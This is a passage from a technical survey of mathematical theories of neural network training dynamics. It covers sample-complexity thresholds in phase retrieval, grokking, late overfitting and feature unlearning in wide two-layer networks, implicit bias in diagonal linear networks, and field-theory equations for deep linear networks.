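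Montanari and Wang locate it with two equations. Let $G$ be the value of $g$ for a representative training example after $t$ steps, which the mean-field equations provide. Then the function $a(\lambda)$ that describes the bulk of the eigenvalues, and the position $\lambda$ of the informative one, satisfy

$$\lambda+\frac1a=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\delta G}{\delta+Ga}\Big],\qquad \lambda=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\delta G z^2}{\delta+Ga}\Big].$$

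As $\delta\to\infty$, the bulk shrinks to the point $\mathbb E[G]$ and the informative eigenvalue approaches $\mathbb E[Gz^2]$, matching the calculation above. The threshold $\delta^*(t)$ is the smallest ratio for which the second equation has a negative solution below the bulk. The network's threshold, $\delta_{\mathrm{NN}}$, is the limit of $\delta^*(t)$ for large $t$, taken after $n$ and $d$ go to infinity. In a wide network, each neuron has its own threshold, and $\delta_{\mathrm{NN}}$ is the lowest of them.

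This is hard to prove because the factors $g_i$ depend on weights trained on the same inputs $x_i$. The proof conditions on the past iterates, as in the discrete-time proof of the mean-field equations, which turns the Hessian into a weighted covariance matrix of new data plus a correction. The rank of this correction depends on the number of steps, neurons and hidden directions, but not on $d$, so it cannot move the bulk of the spectrum. It can create isolated eigenvalues, but the proof shows that only those that solve the second equation have eigenvectors that point towards the hard directions.

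### One neuron on phase retrieval

Montanari and Wang tested the prediction on noiseless labels $y=z^2$ with a single neuron. They used the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. Input dimensions ranged from 1,000 to 4,000, with 60 trials at each ratio and at most 1,000 steps per trial. They counted a trial as successful if the cosine similarity with $\mu_*$ reached 1/2.

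The predicted threshold starts at 4.35 for the initial weights, rises to 5.85 after ten steps and, by extrapolation, levels off at about 6.05. The observed success rate jumped from near zero to near one at about that final value. For a second activation, which is close to $v^2$ for small $v$, the predicted threshold rises from 2.0 to 3.6, and the observed jump was again close to the final value. The prediction uses no parameter fitted to these trials.

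A ratio of 6 is far from the best possible. Spectral methods, which estimate $\mu_*$ from the top eigenvector of $\frac1n\sum_i\Psi(y_i)\,x_ix_i^\top$, achieve weak recovery at any ratio above 0.5 if they use the best function $\Psi$, and no method can achieve it below 0.5. Starting gradient descent from the best spectral estimate instead of a random point reduced the ratio that the neuron needed by about a factor of five.

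Montanari and Wang attribute the inefficiency of the random start to how gradient descent weights the examples. Its second stage also acts like a spectral method, but the loss, the activation function and the earlier steps determine $\Psi$, which is not tuned to detect $\mu_*$. The clearest case is the quadratic-like activation with extremely small starting weights. The gradient is then negligible for many steps, and gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the weights by nearly the same matrix, with $\Psi(y)=\min(y,1)$ for this Huber loss. The two equations above give a threshold of about 2.1 for this choice, which is four times the optimum but well below the 3.6 for weights that start at length 1. The early steps from a unit-length start therefore make the later search harder, and a very small start should need less data.

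In simulations, widening the network to five GeLU neurons lowered the transition to a ratio of about 3.5, with a run counted as successful if its best-aligned neuron reached a similarity of 1/2. The theorem does not cover this case because it applies only to one neuron or to a width $q$ that goes to infinity after $n$ and $d$. In that limit, the smallest eigenvalues come from separate blocks of the Hessian, one per neuron, up to an error of order $1/q$. When the width grew with the dimension, at one neuron per hundred inputs, the transition shifted slightly upwards. It is unknown whether the threshold keeps falling with width at a fixed large dimension.

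### Sudden generalization late in training

Above the threshold, the two stages produce grokking, in which a network first overfits and then, often abruptly, begins to generalize. Montanari and Wang show a run of the GeLU neuron with $d=5{,}000$ and $\delta=17.5$, or 87,500 examples. At first the training loss falls while the test loss stays near its initial value and the weights remain almost orthogonal to $\mu_*$. After about 80 steps the weights turn towards $\mu_*$, the test loss drops, and the gap between the two losses closes.

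In the first stage, the memory correction lowers the error on the training examples, but the network learns nothing that carries over to new ones. Meanwhile, the tiny overlap with $\mu_*$ grows exponentially. It doesn't visibly affect the test loss until it is of order one, so the drop in test loss looks sudden.

The theory also predicts a longer delay as $\delta$ falls towards the threshold, because the informative eigenvalue moves towards the bulk and the overlap grows more slowly. In further runs with $d=5{,}000$ and a learning rate of 0.5, there was no transition at $\delta=5$, which is below the threshold. The transition took about 300 steps at $\delta=10$ and 100 at $\delta=15$. For an overlap that starts near $1/\sqrt{5000}$, these times correspond to average growth of about 1.4% and 4.3% per step. At $\delta=50$ the network learned quickly, with almost no gap between training and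 test loss throughout.

Both losses in the first run level off at about 0.6, even though the neuron has found the right direction. A single GeLU neuron cannot represent $z^2$, so it finds $\mu_*$ without learning the link function. The example differs from the experiments that gave grokking its name, in which networks fitted small algorithmic data sets almost perfectly long before they generalized. Here 5,000 weights cannot fit 87,500 labels, and the early overfitting is only partial.

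### From the spectrum to the training run

Montanari and Wang prove the transition in the Hessian for any fixed number of steps. The proof requires Gaussian inputs, and both the activation function and the loss must have bounded first and second derivatives. The result for large $t$ also assumes that the mean-field dynamics converge. They do not prove this convergence, but it can be checked numerically. The claim that $\delta_{\mathrm{NN}}$ determines what gradient descent learns over some multiple of $\log d$ steps remains a hypothesis. It relies on the expectation that gradient descent near the saddle follows the Hessian there for that long, and the evidence for it is its agreement with simulations.

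Physicists had reached a similar picture for phase retrieval. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020) explains the success of gradient flow through "threshold states", poor minima that attract the weights first. With enough data, these states become unstable and the weights escape towards the signal. In *From Zero to Hero*, Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) followed the Hessian over the whole descent. They kept the length of the weight vector fixed and divided each squared error by one plus the label. At a random start, the Hessian has a downhill direction towards $\mu_*$ once $\delta$ exceeds 1.13. In the threshold states, it has one only when $\delta$ exceeds 6.55. Between these values, the downhill direction exists at first but disappears during training. At $\delta = 5.05$, for example, it is gone by time 3.

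| Setting | Threshold at the start | Threshold late in training | Success from random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU neuron, Huber loss | 4.35 | 6.05 | near 6 |
| Quadratic-like neuron, Huber loss | 2.0 | 3.6 | near 3.6 |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | 1.13 | 6.55 | well below 6.55 |

In an infinite system, the direction disappears before the overlap can grow, so only the late threshold matters. In a finite system, $\log d$ is small, so the overlap can reach order one before the direction disappears. Bonnaire and colleagues show a successful run at $\delta=3.1$ with $d=2{,}048$. They expect the effective threshold to rise only logarithmically with $d$, which would make the infinite-size value inaccurate even for very large problems.

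To test this explanation, they forced the weights to stay orthogonal to $\mu_*$ for 60,000 steps before releasing them. This removed the head start, and the transition moved up to about 5.5 for all the sizes they tried. The remaining difference from 6.55 is unexplained. When training started from the lowest eigenvector of the initial Hessian, which uses the early direction fully, recovery was complete at ratios above about 2.14.

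The close match in the GeLU experiments may therefore be partly due to the small difference between that neuron's early and late thresholds. Montanari and Wang note that learning below $\delta_{\mathrm{NN}}$ is possible at moderate $d$. They object that the physics work relies on the replica method and assumes that gradient descent ends in states whose lowest curvature is exactly zero. They think the resulting picture is correct but the thresholds are not exact in general. Bonnaire and colleagues obtained 6.9 from the replica calculation and 6.55 from sampling the states numerically.

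### Proofs that go beyond a fixed number of steps

Han's long-time analysis follows gradient descent through the search for a hard direction, but only when $\delta$ grows with $d$. Each step of the real run introduces errors relative to population training, of order $1/\sqrt\delta$ from the limited data and up to $1/\sqrt d$ from non-Gaussian inputs. Later steps amplify these errors wherever the population loss has negative curvature.

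The comparison holds until the end of training only if population training converges to $\mu_*$ at a steady exponential rate after an initial search, and its weights stay bounded and spread over many coordinates. The total amplification during the search must also stay well below both $\sqrt\delta$ and $\sqrt d$, unless the problem allows a sharper estimate.

These conditions are mild if the slope of the link function is bounded away from zero on every bounded interval, as it is for the logistic function. The search then takes at most a constant multiple of $\log\log d$ steps, and $\delta$ only needs to exceed a power of $\log d$. With a small enough learning rate, the weights approach $\mu_*$ exponentially fast, up to an error of about $1/\sqrt{\min(d,\delta)}$ times a power of $\log d$.

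Han's theorem has much stricter conditions for phase retrieval. In a few steps, the squared length of the weights falls to about 1/3, the saddle found above. With the link function $z^2$ and the squared loss, the overlap with $\mu_*$ then grows by a factor of about $1+4\eta$ per step until it is of order one. The same instability amplifies the errors by about the same total factor, $\sqrt d$. Errors of order $1/\sqrt\delta$ therefore stay small only if $\delta$ is much larger than $d$, so Han requires many more than $d^2$ examples. Non-Gaussian errors of order $1/\sqrt d$ would also grow to order one, so the theorem requires the third moments of the inputs to vanish, as they do for a Gaussian. For Gaussian inputs, earlier work that Han cites proved convergence from a random start when $\delta$ exceeds a power of $\log d$.

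The requirements on the inputs seem to reflect a real effect of the input distribution, not just the method of proof. Han ran phase retrieval with 3,000 examples and compared Gaussian inputs with random signs, whose third moment is zero, and with shifted exponential variables, whose third moment is nonzero. At $d=50$, training converged with random signs as it did with Gaussian inputs, but exponential variables gave a different result. At $d=100$ and $d=150$, where $\delta$ is 30 and 20, both differed from the Gaussian case. The mean-field limit for a fixed number of steps is the same for all three distributions. A proof of Montanari and Wang's hypothesis at fixed $\delta$ may therefore have to use more about the inputs than their mean and variance.

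## Long training: overfitting in wide two-layer networks and the solutions found by diagonal linear networks

Once a network has found the hidden direction, gradient descent can still reduce the training error by fitting the noise in the labels, and the network may lose what it has learned. If many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, the details of training determine which of them gradient descent reaches. Researchers have studied these effects in wide two-layer networks and in diagonal linear networks, which are linear models whose weights are built from products of parameters. They first take the limit of large $n$ and $d$, then follow the mean-field equations to long times.

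### Width and data growing together

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, consider the network

$$f(x)=\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Gradient flow trains both layers but keeps every $w_j$ at length 1. The $w_j$ start in random directions, and the output weights $a_j$ all start at the same value $a_0$. The units therefore remain interchangeable, and a single function $a(t)$ describes the second layer. The labels come from a single-index model with an easy direction, which the network can start to learn at once.

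The order of limits matters. First $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with the width $q$ and the ratio $\delta=n/d$ fixed, which gives the mean-field equations for that width. Then $q$ and $\delta$ go to infinity with $\alpha=\delta/q=n/(qd)$ fixed. Since the first layer has $qd$ weights, $\alpha$ is the number of training examples per weight. At $\alpha=0.3$ the network has more than three weights per example and can fit noise, although still much narrower than its input.

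The equations for a real network require averages over nonlinear random processes, which are hard to analyse at large width. Montanari and Urbani therefore replace the error on each example, viewed as a function of all the weights, by a Gaussian process with the same mean and covariance. The equations then become explicit. Two functions describe the network and the target:

$$h(u)=\mathbb E\,\sigma(G)\sigma(G'),\qquad \hat\varphi(v)=\mathbb E\,\sigma(G)\varphi_*(G''),$$

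where the standard Gaussians $G$ and $G'$ have correlation $u$, and $G$ and $G''$ have correlation $v$. For given weights, the approximation leaves the test error unchanged, because the test error depends only on means and covariances. It does change the path that the weights take.

### Fitting pure noise

Suppose first that the labels are pure noise with standard deviation $\tau$, so there is nothing to learn. In Montanari and Urbani's time units, an output weight changes at the rate

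$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=\alpha\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i).$$

A rough calculation gives the time needed to fit the noise. For a random $w_j$, the average on the right is close to zero. Adjusting the $d$ entries of $w_j$ to the noise can raise this average to about $\tau\sqrt{d/n}=\tau/\sqrt{\alpha q}$. With $a$ of order one, the force that turns $w_j$ is also of order $1/\sqrt q$, so the unit takes a time of order $\sqrt q$ to turn. After that, $a$ grows at a rate of order $1/\sqrt q$.

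The units' outputs are only weakly correlated with the noise, so the network can fit the noise only once $a$ reaches order $\sqrt q$. Since $a$ grows at a rate of $1/\sqrt q$, this takes a time of order $q$. Montanari and Urbani find the same scales by inserting trial solutions into the mean-field equations. Until $t$ is of order $q$, the training error stays close to that of a network that always predicts zero.

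They also fixed the second layer at $a=\gamma\sqrt q$ and found that gradient flow reaches zero training error only if $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold that increases with $\alpha$. Montanari's lecture slides, *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning* (2025), give values for $h(u)=0.3u+u^2/2$ and $\tau=1$. Training can fit up to 0.262 examples per weight with $\gamma=5/9$, 0.605 with $\gamma=1$ and 0.835 with $\gamma=10/7$. A network with 1,000 units and $\alpha=0.262$ therefore needs output weights of about 17.6. As $\alpha$ approaches its critical value, the time to fit the data grows as the inverse square of the distance between them.

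When the second layer trains too, $\gamma(t)=a(t)/\sqrt q$ grows slowly while everything else adjusts quickly. At each moment, the training error is close to the value it would reach if $\gamma$ stopped changing. Training ends when $\gamma$ reaches the threshold, so the final output weights are about the smallest that let gradient flow fit the noise. The numerical solutions are consistent with this description becoming exact at large width, but nobody has proved it.

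### Learning first, overfitting later

With a real target and $a_0$ of order one, the signal acts much faster than the noise. If $v$ is the overlap of each unit with the hidden direction, the large-width equations at times of order one are

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\alpha a(1-v^2)\big[\hat\varphi'(v)-a\,v\,h'(v^2)\big],\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\alpha\big[\hat\varphi(v)-a\,h(v^2)\big].$$

The width does not appear in these equations. In one example, the activation function equals the link function, with $h(u)=\hat\varphi(u)=0.9u+u^3/6$, $\alpha=0.3$, $a_0=1$ and noise of standard deviation 0.3. The overlap starts at zero and initially grows by 0.27 per unit of time. Both $v$ and $a$ end at 1, where the network equals the target and the test error is 0.09, the variance of the noise. Training and test error are equal throughout.

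This state does not last because the next correction, of order $1/q$, makes $a$ grow by an extra amount proportional to $t/q$. The large-width equations therefore fail when $t$ is of order $q$. In the numerical solutions, $a$ then grows to order $\sqrt q$, the training error goes to zero, and the test error rises.

Meanwhile, the overlap of each unit with the hidden direction shrinks to the order of $1/\sqrt q$. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The loss is only partial, because $q$ units with output weights of order $\sqrt q/q$ and overlaps of order $1/\sqrt q$ still add up to a linear function of the hidden projection of order one. The quadratic and higher parts involve higher powers of the overlap and vanish as the width grows. The final test error is close to

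$$\tau^2+\mathbb E\,\varphi_*^2-\frac{\hat\varphi'(0)^2}{h'(0)}+\gamma^2\big[h(1)-h'(0)\big],$$

with $\gamma$ at the threshold for fitting the data. The first three terms are the error of the best linear predictor, and the last comes from a random nonlinear function that the network adds. In the example the linear predictor alone has an error of 0.257, so complete training nearly triples the test error or does worse.

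### Starting with large output weights

If the network instead starts with $a_0=\gamma_0\sqrt q$, the scale associated with lazy training, it learns the linear part of the target within a time of order $1/q$, while the first-layer weights barely move. By then its test error has reached the value given by the formula above with $\gamma=\gamma_0$. For $\gamma_0=1$, the test error in the example is 0.423, compared with 0.09 from the smaller initialization.

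At times of order one, the first-layer weights move substantially, so training is "lazy" only at the beginning. But the weights move at right angles to the hidden direction, and the network only fits noise. The nonlinear part of the target acts as additional noise, which raises the effective noise variance from 0.09 to 0.257.

| Starting output weights | Time | Pure-noise labels | Labels with a signal |
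|---|---|---|---|
| order 1 | order 1 | almost no change in error | learns the target, no overfitting |
| order 1 | order $\sqrt q$ | units turn towards the noise, same training error | no separate stage |
| order 1 | order $q$ or later | fits the noise | overfits and loses nonlinear features |
| order $\sqrt q$ | order $1/q$ | removes the linear part of its random initial function | learns the linear part of the target |
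| order $\sqrt q$ | order 1 | fits the noise if $\gamma_0$ is above the threshold | same, with constant test error |
| order $\sqrt q$ | order $q$ | otherwise, output weights grow until it can | same, with rising test error |

Widening a network with large output weights can increase its test error. If $h$ has a quadratic term, the learned quadratic part of the target shrinks like $1/\sqrt q$. In the numerical solutions, the test error first falls and then rises with width, approaching its limit from below. Montanari and Urbani cite earlier experiments on real networks that match this pattern. Without a quadratic term, the test error typically falls steadily as width grows.

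### Numerical checks and proofs

Montanari and Urbani tested the Gaussian approximation by training real two-layer networks with stochastic gradient descent. In the example above, with $d=200$, the predicted output weights, training errors and test errors agreed well with the simulations. Montanari's slides show this comparison for widths from 32 to 512. The widest networks had more units than inputs, which is outside the assumed order of limits, so the theory does not guarantee the agreement there. For pure noise, the solutions for widths from 8 to 16,384 fall nearly on one curve when $a/\sqrt q$ is plotted against $t/q$.

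The time scale is less certain when the labels contain a signal. Montanari and Urbani expect the output weights to reach the order of $\sqrt q$ at a time proportional to $q$, but say they cannot determine the precise scaling from their numerical solutions.

Their proofs cover much less than the numerical picture, though they apply to the real network without the Gaussian approximation. For bounded, smooth enough activation functions, they show that

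$$\text{test error}-\text{training error}\le\frac{C\,(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt q}$$

with high probability, where $C$ and $a_1$ do not depend on the width. The argument combines a bound on how fast the output weights can grow with a 1996 theorem of Bartlett, which limits overfitting in terms of their average size. It rules out overfitting before a time of order $q^{1/4}$, which is 10 for a width of 10,000, while the predicted time is of order 10,000. A second result shows that a real network follows the equations for $v$ and $a$ up to a time of order $(\log q)^{1/3}$. The late overfitting and the loss of features have no proof. The theorem of Celentano and colleagues justifies the mean-field equations without the Gaussian approximation, but only for a fixed width and a fixed time.

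Montanari and Urbani conclude that overfitting starts later in larger networks, but this holds at fixed $\alpha$, so the larger network also gets proportionally more data. Bartlett's bound depends on $a\sqrt{d/n}$, so widening the network on the same data set would leave the bound unchanged. It is also unknown whether deep networks behave the same way. Urbani (2026), in *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)*, still describes the training dynamics of deeper networks as an open challenge.

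### Losing features without overfitting

A network that never reuses an example can also lose its features. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, trained two-layer networks on a fresh batch of size proportional to $d$ at every step. In the limit of infinite width, they obtained the same two equations for $v$ and $a$, apart from the time unit.

The overlap changes quickly at first, while $a$ hardly moves. The overlap settles where the bracket in its equation is zero, on the curve $a=\hat\varphi'(v)/\big(v\,h'(v^2)\big)$. The network then drifts slowly along this curve, either towards a nonzero overlap or towards $v=0$ and infinite $a$. In the second case the product $av$ approaches $\hat\varphi'(0)/h'(0)$, so again only the linear part of the target remains.

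The direction of the drift depends on the link function, the activation function and $a_0$. Features can disappear if the activation function has low-order nonlinear terms that the target lacks, or if the leading shared nonlinear terms have opposite signs. The starting output weights must also be large enough. For one pair that Imai and colleagues simulated, $h(u)=u+2u^2+6u^3$ and $\hat\varphi(v)=v-4v^2+6v^3$, their condition for features to disappear holds for any $a_0$ above about 0.38. The overlap then falls like $t^{-1/3}$, so it halves each time the training time grows eightfold.

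They prove this in the limit where fast and slow changes separate completely. In general, the separation itself has only been observed numerically. Simulations with 500 and 1,000 units showed the predicted decline over 10,000 steps.

Imai and colleagues present their theorem as a more precise account of what Montanari and Urbani found, but the two mechanisms differ. In the example with the test error of 0.09, the activation function equals the link function, so the conditions for losing features on fresh data do not hold. The network in that example loses its features because it fits noise in a finite data set. With fresh data, the mismatch between the activation and link functions causes the loss. The test error then keeps falling while the overlap shrinks, but it ends higher than it would if the network had kept its features.

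### Diagonal linear networks: one equation for each weight

Selection among perfect fits is easier to analyse in a model that computes only linear functions. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, study

$$f(x)=w\cdot x,\qquad w_i=\tfrac12\big(u_i^2-v_i^2\big),$$

where gradient flow trains the parameters $u_i$ and $v_i$, all of which start at $\beta$. (These $v_i$ are parameters, not overlaps.) Every weight therefore starts at zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The labels are linear in the input with noise, and $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. The loss may include a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squares of the parameters. Below, the weights are scaled so that their typical size is 1.

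Let $g_i$ be the suitably scaled gradient of the squared loss with respect to $w_i$. The parameters follow

$$\dot u_i=-\tfrac12(g_i+\lambda)u_i,\qquad \dot v_i=-\tfrac12(-g_i+\lambda)v_i ,$$

so the product $u_iv_i$ does not depend on the data and equals $\beta^2e^{-\lambda t}$. This allows us to eliminate both parameters:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\sqrt{w^2+\beta^4e^{-2\lambda t}}\;g(t)-\lambda w .$$

The square root acts as a learning rate that depends on the weight. For large $\beta$, this rate is nearly the same for all weights. For small $\beta$, weights near zero hardly move, while those that have already grown move faster.

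The mean-field calculation replaces the gradient by

$$g(t)=\frac{z(t)}{\delta}+w(t)-w_*-\int_0^tR_f(t,s)\,\big(w(s)-w_*\big)\,ds ,$$

where $w_*$ is the target weight and $z$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\delta\,C_f(t,s)$. The function $C_f$ is the correlation function of the residuals, and $R_f$ gives the memory correction. As in linear regression, self-consistency conditions fix both functions. The only new feature is the square root, but it makes the equation for the weight nonlinear.

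### How the starting scale selects the solution

Without a penalty and with fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. The equation for $w$ shows which one gradient flow reaches. For $\lambda=0$, dividing by the square root gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sinh^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{w_i}{\beta^2}\Big)=-g_i .$$

The vector $g$ is always a combination of the training inputs, so its integral over time is one too. The final values of $\sinh^{-1}(w_i/\beta^2)$ therefore form such a combination. That is exactly the condition for minimizing

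$$J_\beta(w)=\beta^2\sum_iJ\Big(\frac{w_i}{\beta^2}\Big),\qquad J(x)=x\sinh^{-1}(x)-\sqrt{1+x^2}+1,$$

among all weight vectors that fit the data, because the derivative of $J$ is $\sinh^{-1}$. Woodworth and colleagues proved this in 2020 for any data set. Nishiyama and Imaizumi recover it from the mean-field equations, which also predict the test error of the selected solution.

For large $\beta$, $J_\beta$ is proportional to the sum of squared weights, as in ordinary linear regression started from zero. For very small $\beta$, it becomes proportional to the sum of absolute weights, which favours sparse solutions. For example, a single weight of 1 and four weights of 0.5 have the same sum of squares, and at $\beta=10$ they have practically the same $J_\beta$. For the four weights, $J_\beta$ is 1.68 times as large as for the single weight at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.84 times as large at $\beta=0.01$.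 This ratio approaches 2 only logarithmically as $\beta$ decreases, so a strong bias towards sparsity requires a very small initialization.

The starting scale does not affect the final solution in the other cases. With more examples than dimensions and no penalty, training ends at the least-squares solution. With a positive penalty, it ends at the lasso solution, which minimizes the squared loss plus a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) covers deeper diagonal networks in the limit where the starting scale goes to zero.

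### Better solutions take longer

The starting scale also determines the speed. With unlimited data, small $\beta$ and no penalty, a weight first grows like $\frac12\beta^2e^{|w_*|t}$ and becomes noticeable at about

$$t=\frac{2\log(1/\beta)}{|w_*|}.$$

With $\beta=0.01$, this is 9.2 for a target weight of 1 and 18.4 for a target weight of 0.5. The loss therefore stays on a plateau at first, then falls as the network learns the weights one after another, from largest to smallest.

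Convergence is also slow near the end of training. Near its target, a weight's remaining error shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{w_*^2+\beta^4}$. If the target is zero, the rate is $\beta^2$, so reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 slows the decay by a factor of 100. With limited data, Nishiyama and Imaizumi find that the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks like $e^{-2\gamma t}$. The rate $\gamma$ (unrelated to the output weights above) solves a nonlinear equation and falls as $\beta$ falls. With fewer examples than dimensions and a sparse target, a smaller initialization gives a lower final test error but takes longer to reach it. With a penalty, some weights converge arbitrarily slowly and the loss falls more slowly than any exponential.

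They checked these predictions with $d=500$ and a target in which about a tenth of the weights were 1 and the rest 0. At $\delta=0.5$, the final test errors and convergence rates closely matched the predictions. On gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the final test errors still agreed well. The convergence rates differed from the predictions, but smaller initializations still led to slower convergence.

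The proof of the mean-field equations holds for a modified network that cuts off very large parameters, and only up to a fixed time. It allows non-Gaussian inputs with independent, light-tailed entries. The convergence rates and the separation into stages come from non-rigorous calculations.

### When to stop

When the wide two-layer network starts with small output weights, the best time to stop training is after it has learned the target and before those weights have grown. This window runs from times of order one to times of order $q$, so the exact stopping time hardly matters in a large network. If the output weights start large, early stopping helps much less, because the test error plateaus at a high value almost immediately.

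Stopping the training of a diagonal network once the training error is near zero can leave the test error high. Suppose $\beta=10$, $\lambda=0.1$ and there are fewer examples than dimensions. The network fits the data within a time of order $1/\beta^2=0.01$, but with many small weights and a high test error. The penalty takes effect only when $\beta^2e^{-\lambda t}$ has fallen to order one, at about $t=2\log(\beta)/\lambda=46$. The weights then quickly become sparse and the test error drops, which Nishiyama and Imaizumi relate to grokking. With a small initialization and no penalty, stopping early instead leaves out the weights with small targets. At $\beta=0.01$ and $t=12$, for example, only weights with targets above about 0.77 have become noticeable.

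Both models end at solutions that are small in some sense, but this is not equally useful in both. The two-layer network can represent its target with output weights of 1, whereas fitting the noisy labels requires output weights of order $\sqrt q$. The smallest weights that fit the data are therefore far from those that represent the target, and training has to stop before the network fits the data. In a diagonal network with a sparse target and little noise, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights can be close to the target, so training to the end is worthwhile.

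## Deep linear networks whose width grows with the data

In a diagonal linear network each weight has its own two parameters, so there is no width to vary. An ordinary deep linear network multiplies full matrices, and its hidden layers can be narrower or wider than its input. If the width $q$ grows along with $n$ and $d$, the fixed-width theorem for deep networks does not apply. The equations for this case build on an earlier theory in which only the width goes to infinity.

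### Kernels at infinite width

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) describes a deep nonlinear network by two kernels per hidden layer. The feature kernel $\Phi_{ij}(t,s)$ is the average, over the layer's units, of the activation on example $i$ at time $t$ times the activation on example $j$ at time $s$. The gradient kernel $G_{ij}(t,s)$ is the same average for the back-propagated signals. The neural tangent kernel is the sum, over layers, of each layer's gradient kernel times the feature kernel of the layer below. It changes during training and determines how the network's outputs evolve.

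As $q$ goes to infinity with $n$, $d$ and the training time fixed, the kernels become deterministic and the units of a layer become independent draws from one distribution. The input $h_i(t)$ of a representative unit on example $i$ is

$$h_i(t)=u_i(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_{j=1}^n\big[A_{ij}(t,s)+\Delta_j(s)\,\Phi_{ij}(t,s)\big]\,g_j(s)\,ds ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the feature kernel of the layer below, $\Delta_j$ is the error on example $j$ and $g_j$ is the unit's back-propagated signal. The number $\gamma_0$ sets how far the features move, and $\gamma_0\to0$ gives lazy training. The term with $\Delta_j\Phi_{ij}$ comes from the weight updates. The other two terms come from the random starting weights, which never leave the weight matrix.

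Suppose a unit has starting weights $W_{k}$ to the units $k$ below it. The forward pass sums many activations multiplied by these random weights, which gives Gaussian noise $u$ with covariance $\Phi$. The backward pass has already used the same weights to send the unit's signal $g$ to the layer below, and training then changed each lower unit $k$ by a small amount proportional to $W_kg$. On the next forward pass, the weights multiply these changes again, and the products $W_k^2g$ add up because they all have the same signs as $g$. The response function $A$ measures this effect. The equation for the backward pass has the same form, with noise of covariance $G$ from the layer above and a response function $B$, because the signals sent down through the weights depend on activations sent up through them.

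Some earlier work treated the forward and backward weights as independent, which amounts to setting $A=B=0$. This approximation is accurate at the start of training or for small $\gamma_0$. In a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, 100 examples and $\gamma_0=1$, it gave the wrong loss curve, while the full equations matched the simulation.

The derivation uses non-rigorous physics methods, but at $\gamma_0=1$ it recovers the limit that Tensor programs had given. For ten images and a tanh network, the predicted kernels almost perfectly matched those of real networks at widths of about 500 and above. However, over $T$ time steps each kernel has $n^2T^2$ entries, or ten billion for 1,000 examples and 100 steps, and solving the equations takes time of order $n^3T^3$. Using the theory takes less computation than training the network only if $q$ is much larger than $nT$. The theory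 also takes the training set as given, so it doesn't give a formula for how the test error depends on the amount of data.

### One hidden layer, with three sizes growing

In a linear network, every example passes through the same linear map, so one can add up the inputs, weighted by their errors, and send the total through the network instead of sending $n$ separate signals. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, used this to average over the data as well as the weights, with $n$, $d$ and the width $q$ all growing in proportion. This adds a width ratio, $\nu=q/d$, to the existing ratio $\delta=n/d$.

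Take the network

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma_0q}\sum_{j=1}^q a_j\,w_j\cdot x ,$$

with all weights starting as independent standard Gaussians. Subtract its starting output, so that training begins from a prediction of zero. (Without this step the starting output has variance $1/(\nu\gamma_0^2)$, which diverges in the lazy limit.) The labels are $\mu_*\cdot x+\xi$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $\mu_*$ of length 1. Let $v$ be $\sqrt d$ times the error of the network's effective weight vector, $\Delta_i$ the residual on example $i$, and

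$$b=\frac{\sqrt d}{n}\sum_i\Delta_ix_i,\qquad h_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,w_j\cdot b .$$

The vector $b$ is the total error signal, and $h_j$ is the part of it that reaches hidden unit $j$. With a learning rate of $\eta q\gamma_0^2$, one step of gradient descent adds $\eta\gamma_0h_j$ to $a_j$ and $(\eta\gamma_0/\sqrt d)\,a_jb$ to $w_j$.

The limit describes one representative entry of each vector:

$$v(t)=v(0)-\big[r(t)-r(0)\big]-\sum_{s<t}\Big[\frac{1}{\gamma_0}R_a(t,s)+\eta\,C_a(t,s)\Big]b(s),$$

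$$b(t)=u(t)+\sum_{s\le t}R_\Delta(t,s)\,v(s),\qquad \Delta(t)=g(t)+\xi+\frac1\delta\sum_{s<t}R_v(t,s)\,\Delta(s),$$

$$h(t)=z(t)+\frac{1}{\nu\gamma_0}\sum_{s\le t}R_b(t,s)\,a(s)+\eta\gamma_0\sum_{s<t}C_b(t,s)\,a(s),\qquad a(t+1)=a(t)+\eta\gamma_0\,h(t).$$

Four correlation functions and four response functions close the system:

| Quantity | Entries | Correlation | Gaussian noise and its covariance | Response |
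|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error $v$ | $d$ | $C_v$ | $r$, with $C_a/(\nu\gamma_0^2)$ | $R_v$, to $u$ |
| Error signal $b$ | $d$ | $C_b$ | $u$, with $C_\Delta/\delta$ | $R_b$, to $r$ |
| Residual $\Delta$ | $n$ | $C_\Delta$ | $g$, with $C_v$ | $R_\Delta$, to $g$ |
| Output weight $a$ | $q$ | $C_a$ | $z$, with $C_b$, through $h$ | $R_a$, to $z$ |

The test error is $C_v(t,t)+\sigma^2$ and the training error is $C_\Delta(t,t)$. The two random matrices appear in the same way. Limited data adds noise and memory of order $1/\delta$, as in linear regression, and limited width adds noise and memory of order $1/\nu$.

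One step shows the effect. Keep $\delta=2$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$ from the linear regression example and set $\eta=0.25$, since two trained layers make the effective step twice as large. Then $R_a(1,0)=0.25\,\gamma_0$ and $C_a(1,0)=1$, so

$$v(1)=0.5\,v(0)-0.5\,u(0)-\big[r(1)-r(0)\big].$$

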